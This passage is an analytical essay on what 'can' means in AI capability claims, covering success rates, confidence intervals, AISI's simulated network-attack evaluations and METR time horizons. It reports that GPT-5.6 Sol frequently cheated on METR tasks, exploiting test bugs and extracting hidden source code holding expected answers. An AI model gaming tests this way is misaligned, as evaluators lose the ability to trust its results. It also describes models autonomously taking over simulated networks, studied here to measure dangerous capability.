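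### How the stakes change the level

People who use the same model may need different things from it. A programmer with a good set of tests needs only one success in a few runs, which B will nearly always provide. A firm that sends answers to customers without checking them needs every answer to be right, and B has only an 8% chance of getting five right in a row.

Jaster notes a similar variation in how we compare people. We may judge pianists by their best performance, hedge fund managers by their average, and emergency doctors by their worst. The programmer judges B by its best performance, while the firm has to judge it by its worst.

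The required success rate can be calculated from the user's possible gain and loss. Suppose the user gains G from a right answer and loses L from a wrong one. Relying on a single unchecked run is worthwhile on average if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must be greater than L/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, p must be above 0.9, and B isn't good enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, any p above 0.1 is enough.

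On the success view, the stakes can also affect whether "the model can solve these problems" is true. The firm and the programmer can both speak truly when one says that B can't solve them and the other says that it can, because their contexts set different levels. The drawback is that they then don't contradict each other, although they sound as if they do. Alternatively, "can" has a single level and the stakes only affect what it is sensible to do, but examples as different as Bolt's record and a short putt suggest that there is no such level. In practice, it matters little which view is right if the speaker states the success rate and the listener knows the stakes.

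The case for the existential reading is strongest for dangerous tasks. If a model helps somebody break into a power station's computers once, it doesn't matter that it failed on the previous fifty runs. This is a reason to think that a single success is enough to show a dangerous capability.

The argument assumes that the attacker can try again as often as he likes, that failures have no consequences for him, and that he can recognise success. Someone breaking into a computer system can see whether he is in, so the last condition may hold, but the other two may not. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a 5% risk that somebody notices and stops the attack. With C, the attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, so he has only a 17% chance of succeeding before somebody stops him, compared with 97% with B. If failures had no consequences and he could make 500 attempts, he would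 almost certainly succeed with either model.

A single success is also weak evidence about p. A model that succeeds on one run out of ten might have a true rate of 1% or of 40%. The danger depends on how likely the model is to succeed within the number of attempts an attacker can make, and on whether the attacker could have succeeded as easily without the model. A single success is a good reason to measure both, especially if the possible harm is great.

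### Between "can" and "cannot"

"Cannot" seems to require a success rate close to zero, which leaves a gap between "cannot" and "can" where neither word fits. If "cannot" applied to every success rate below a 0.9 threshold for "can", we would have to say that B can't solve any of the ten problems. But the next run will probably produce a solution, and anyone who had said that B couldn't find one would have to take it back. The asymmetry that Kendrick noticed between "can" and "can't" also supports this reading. The transitional problems in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* form such a gap, between success rates of 0.023 and 0.125.

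This gap explains why the claim about dangerous capabilities is partly right. The case for releasing a model without safeguards depends on the model being unable to do the dangerous thing. One genuine success is usually enough to refute that, though it doesn't show that the model can do the thing regularly. An evaluator who reports the success as "the model can do it" goes beyond the evidence, and a developer who replies that the model can't do it reliably still hasn't shown that the model is unable to do it.

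The sentence about ten problems also has another kind of gap. "A can solve these problems" is false or doubtful, but "A cannot solve these problems" sounds wrong too, since it suggests that A solves none of them. Kendrick observed the same of "the townspeople are asleep" and "the townspeople are not asleep" when half the town is awake. For A, the speaker can fix this by naming the problems it solves. If a model's success rate is 5% on every problem, no list would help, so the speaker has to give the rate.

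The question is more puzzling for a single run. It seems that if somebody can't do something, she won't do it. But *Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) describes a darts player who can be sure of getting one of two results without having the ability to get either in particular. If "can't" always implied "won't", and she couldn't get either result, then she would get neither, which is false. The paper's solution is that a claim about what somebody can do on an occasion may be neither true nor false while the outcome is still open. On this view, before B starts its next run, it is neither true nor false that B can solve the problem on that run. There can still be a definite answer to the more general question of whether B can solve such problems.

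Testers need many more runs to say "cannot" than to say "can". Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. So after ten runs, the four problems that A never solves look the same as most of the problems that C solves once in a hundred runs. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 failures in a row.

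## What do published capability results count as "can", and what do readers infer?

When a single run takes hours, testers rarely do anywhere near 300. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network. It published the result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

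### The first model to finish

The simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and AISI called the model the first to solve the simulation from start to finish. That is an existential claim, since one success would have made it true. On a threshold reading that requires a 50% success rate, three successes in ten suggest that the model can't solve it yet.

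"First" also depends on how many attempts the other models had. AISI ran several earlier models only five times each with the full budget of 100 million tokens. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all five attempts about 59% of the time, so one of them might have finished with more attempts. AISI does have other evidence that they were further behind, since Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

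Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would do better with more tokens. The simulated network had no active defenders, and triggering an alarm had no consequences for the model. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

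AISI also wrote that Mythos Preview "could not complete" a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. This doesn't necessarily show a weakness with such systems, AISI added, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI didn't say in the post how many attempts the model had. A few weeks later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer saved version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" was therefore a claim about the earlier version, and someone who repeated it in May would have been wrong about the newer one.

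### What ten attempts support

A common way to express the uncertainty in such counts is the Wilson interval. If k of n runs succeed, and p̂ is the share k/n, the interval runs between these two values:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. A simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when every run has the same outcome. After ten failures it gives an interval from 0 to 0, even though ten failures can't prove that success is impossible.

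| Result | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Any model that never succeeds | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

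The upper limit on the success rate after ten straight failures is often given as 26%. This is a one-sided limit, the success rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time.

Three successes in ten attempts are strong evidence that the earlier checkpoint's success rate wasn't negligible, but they don't show whether it was above or below a half. They also don't show much about the difference between the checkpoints. If both were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 80 attempts with 24 successes to narrow the interval to roughly 21% to 41%, which could take eight billion tokens at 100 million per attempt.

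More runs wouldn't make the result apply more widely. The interval describes one simulation under one set of conditions, and AISI has only two simulations of this kind. A model that finished The Last Ones every time might still fail on a network arranged differently.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known threshold figures. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR times how long people take to complete software tasks, measures a model's average success rate on each task, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this measures how long the work takes people, not how long the model can keep running.

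The choice of 50% makes a large difference. On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. We can see why from the shape of the curve. If t is the time a task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, the success rate is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the two horizons of Opus 4.5 give a value of about 0.58. At that value, the success rate would fall slowly, from about 71% on one-hour tasks to 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks. "It can do tasks of up to 4 hours 49 minutes" is therefore misleading, because the model fails many much shorter tasks and completes some much longer ones.

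A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the model solves half the tasks of that length every time or every task half the time. AISI's results for cybersecurity tasks, for which it calculates similar horizons, show that this can matter. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The limit thus explains its failures on the sixth task, and on Fara's account we could treat them as permissible exceptions. AISI still counts them as failures. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

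AISI also gives an example of a fully stated horizon. It estimates that, in its setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that resemble those in its test and take an expert 16 minutes. The human times are less certain than they appear, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

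Horizon estimates can be very imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimates also depend on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the earlier ranges. That result is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't address Witkin's objection that the tasks are unrealistic. Software can score all of them automatically, and hardly any require the model to manage a limited resource or penalize it for a mistake.

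### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task rules out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

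| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's success rate depends on how evaluators count the runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly four times, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% (four out of six) if we exclude them.

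METR's usual method measures how often a model completes the task within the rules. A user who wants working software has good reason to prefer this method, since a program that exposes the hidden tests is no use to anyone else. But it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating, because some of the cheating runs might have succeeded honestly.

Excluding the cheating runs is close to Harding and Sharadin's proposal, which counts only outputs directed at the task. But a model may cheat mainly when it can't find an honest solution. If so, most of the excluded runs would otherwise have failed, and excluding them makes the model look more capable than it is. Excluding them also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

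The ranking of models depends on the same choice. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would amount to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR still had to advise on risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach that level and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it didn't regard any of the three horizons as a sound measurement. So "below Critical" doesn't mean that the model fell below a particular success rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication,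 although METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

### Nearly half of the tasks, or sixteen minutes

Companies have also begun publishing success rates for work in their own laboratories. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents worked without human intervention, though work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

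These are bare rates, so 46% could describe agents like model A, which always solves some problems and never solves others, or like model B, which solves every problem some of the time. OpenAI's breakdown is closer to A, though far from all-or-nothing. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. Those two figures are more useful to a research manager than the average.

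In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to calculate that agents there handle tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% success. He puts the figure at Google at about nine minutes. He contrasts these results with the four hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached at 80% on METR's benchmark.

Both descriptions of OpenAI's agents can be true. The agents can complete nearly half of tasks that last several hours and still be reliable only on tasks of up to about a quarter of an hour. If we take three hours and six hours as typical of the two groups of tasks and fit the same kind of curve as before through 46% and 35%, the curve reaches 50% at about 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% at about 17 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

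The contrast with METR's benchmark is harder to interpret. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes the programmers four hours could take the expert less than half an hour. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain fully, and he attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. In Fara's terms, he classified some failures as permissible exceptions and left them out. That seems reasonable, but his 16-minute figure therefore depends partly on his judgement about which failures should count. He discusses the uncertainty in an appendix.

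### What happens to the success rate in a headline

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, published in April, Lee (2026) described the models on METR's chart as able to "complete" tasks of a certain length, including twelve-hour tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. He also reported that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's staff had warned against taking the estimate too seriously. Other accounts leave out more. A headline in The Decoder said that Mythos was the first model to clear all of AISI's attack simulations. There were two simulations, and the article reported that Mythos succeeded at one of them, The Last Ones, in six out of ten attempts.

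METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Two days later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models could complete tasks that would take a human expert about a working week. His headline gives no success rate, though it adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains this failure. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

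The claim "the model can complete tasks that take a week" is easy to overread because "tasks that take a week" can mean such tasks in general or only some of them. Similarly, "she eats mushrooms" is about mushrooms in general, while "she picked mushrooms" is about only some of them. The weaker reading of the claim is true if the model completes some week-long tasks. The stronger reading implies that a manager could hand over almost any week-long task and expect to get it back finished. A 50% horizon of one week means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks of that length in METR's collection, which matches neither reading.

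Cimpian's experiments suggest that readers are likely to overestimate how often a model succeeds. People who heard a generic sentence about an invented animal took it to cover nearly all of those animals, although some accepted the same sentence when it was true of only 10%. Similarly, a journalist could accept "AI can do week-long tasks" on the evidence of a 50% horizon and leave readers thinking the success rate is much higher. But the participants judged sentences about animals' features, so extending the result to "can" is only a plausible guess.

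Readers may also draw conclusions about matters the test didn't cover. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many people took METR's first study of time horizons, published in 2025, as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. The essay argues that the study offers little evidence about this, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

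### When language models write the summary

Many people now read language-model summaries of scientific results. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how well such summaries preserve the limits of a finding. They obtained 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles, using ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek.

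Experts then checked whether each text limited its conclusions to the people studied or contained at least one broader claim. They looked for three kinds:

- generics, such as "parental warmth is protective", which have no word for how many;
- claims in the present tense, where a past-tense sentence would report only what happened in the study;
- recommendations, such as advice that doctors should use a treatment.

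A researcher who didn't know where the texts came from checked 100 of them, and agreement with the first coders was high.

Overall, the odds that a text contained a broader claim were about twice as high for the models' summaries as for the original abstracts, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broader claim. After a simple request for a summary, 89 of 100 summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B contained one, compared with 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models showed a statistically significant difference from the abstracts. In the breakdown for the older models, the most frequent change was from a claim about a stated number or group to a generic.

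Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broader claim. The figure rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 89 to 93 for LLaMA 3.3, but fell to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Summaries produced at temperature zero had 76% lower odds of a broader claim than those produced at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same studies that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles in how broad their claims were. The odds of a broader claim were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'.

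One example concerns a drug for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in patients treated with or without metformin or basal insulin. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

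A capability result depends on details of the same sort. "It took over the simulated network in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens" could easily become "it can take over networks". But Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test reports about AI models, and most of their comparisons used medical texts. They tested the newest models in March 2025, and later ones may do better or worse. They also took the original text as the standard and didn't ask whether a broader claim would have been justified, so some of the changes may have been harmless. Even so, the more times a result is restated, the more chances there are to leave out its conditions.

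### What to put in the report

Evaluators can't control how others retell their results, but they can state them completely in the first place. METR (2025) mentions two efforts to standardise this, and its staff contributed to both. STREAM covers the information companies should share to show how rigorous their evaluations are, and for now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

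For a claim that a model can or can't do something, five pieces of information do most of the work:

- The problems: how many there were, how the testers chose them, and the results for each one.
- The runs: how many attempts the model had at each problem, how many succeeded, and an interval for the success rate. A report of zero successes needs the interval most.
- The budget and other conditions: the limits on tokens and time, the tools, the prompt, and which checkpoint the testers used.
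- The success criterion: what counted as completing the task, and who or what checked it. A test with automatic scoring needs a rule about cheating as well.
- The discounted failures: how many runs the testers left out, for what reasons, and what the result would be if they had counted them. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good model to follow.

Most of this fits into a short paragraph. For AISI's first result, it could be: "We gave the April checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at one simulated attack on an undefended network, starting with access to the network and using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It took over the whole network in three of them (95% interval for the success rate: 11% to 60%)." AISI's post gives all these details except the interval, which can be calculated from them. AISI doesn't report there whether it left out any attempts, for example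 because the simulation crashed. If it had replaced two crashed attempts, the result would still be three out of ten, but if the model had caused the crashes, a reader might want to count them and call it three out of twelve.
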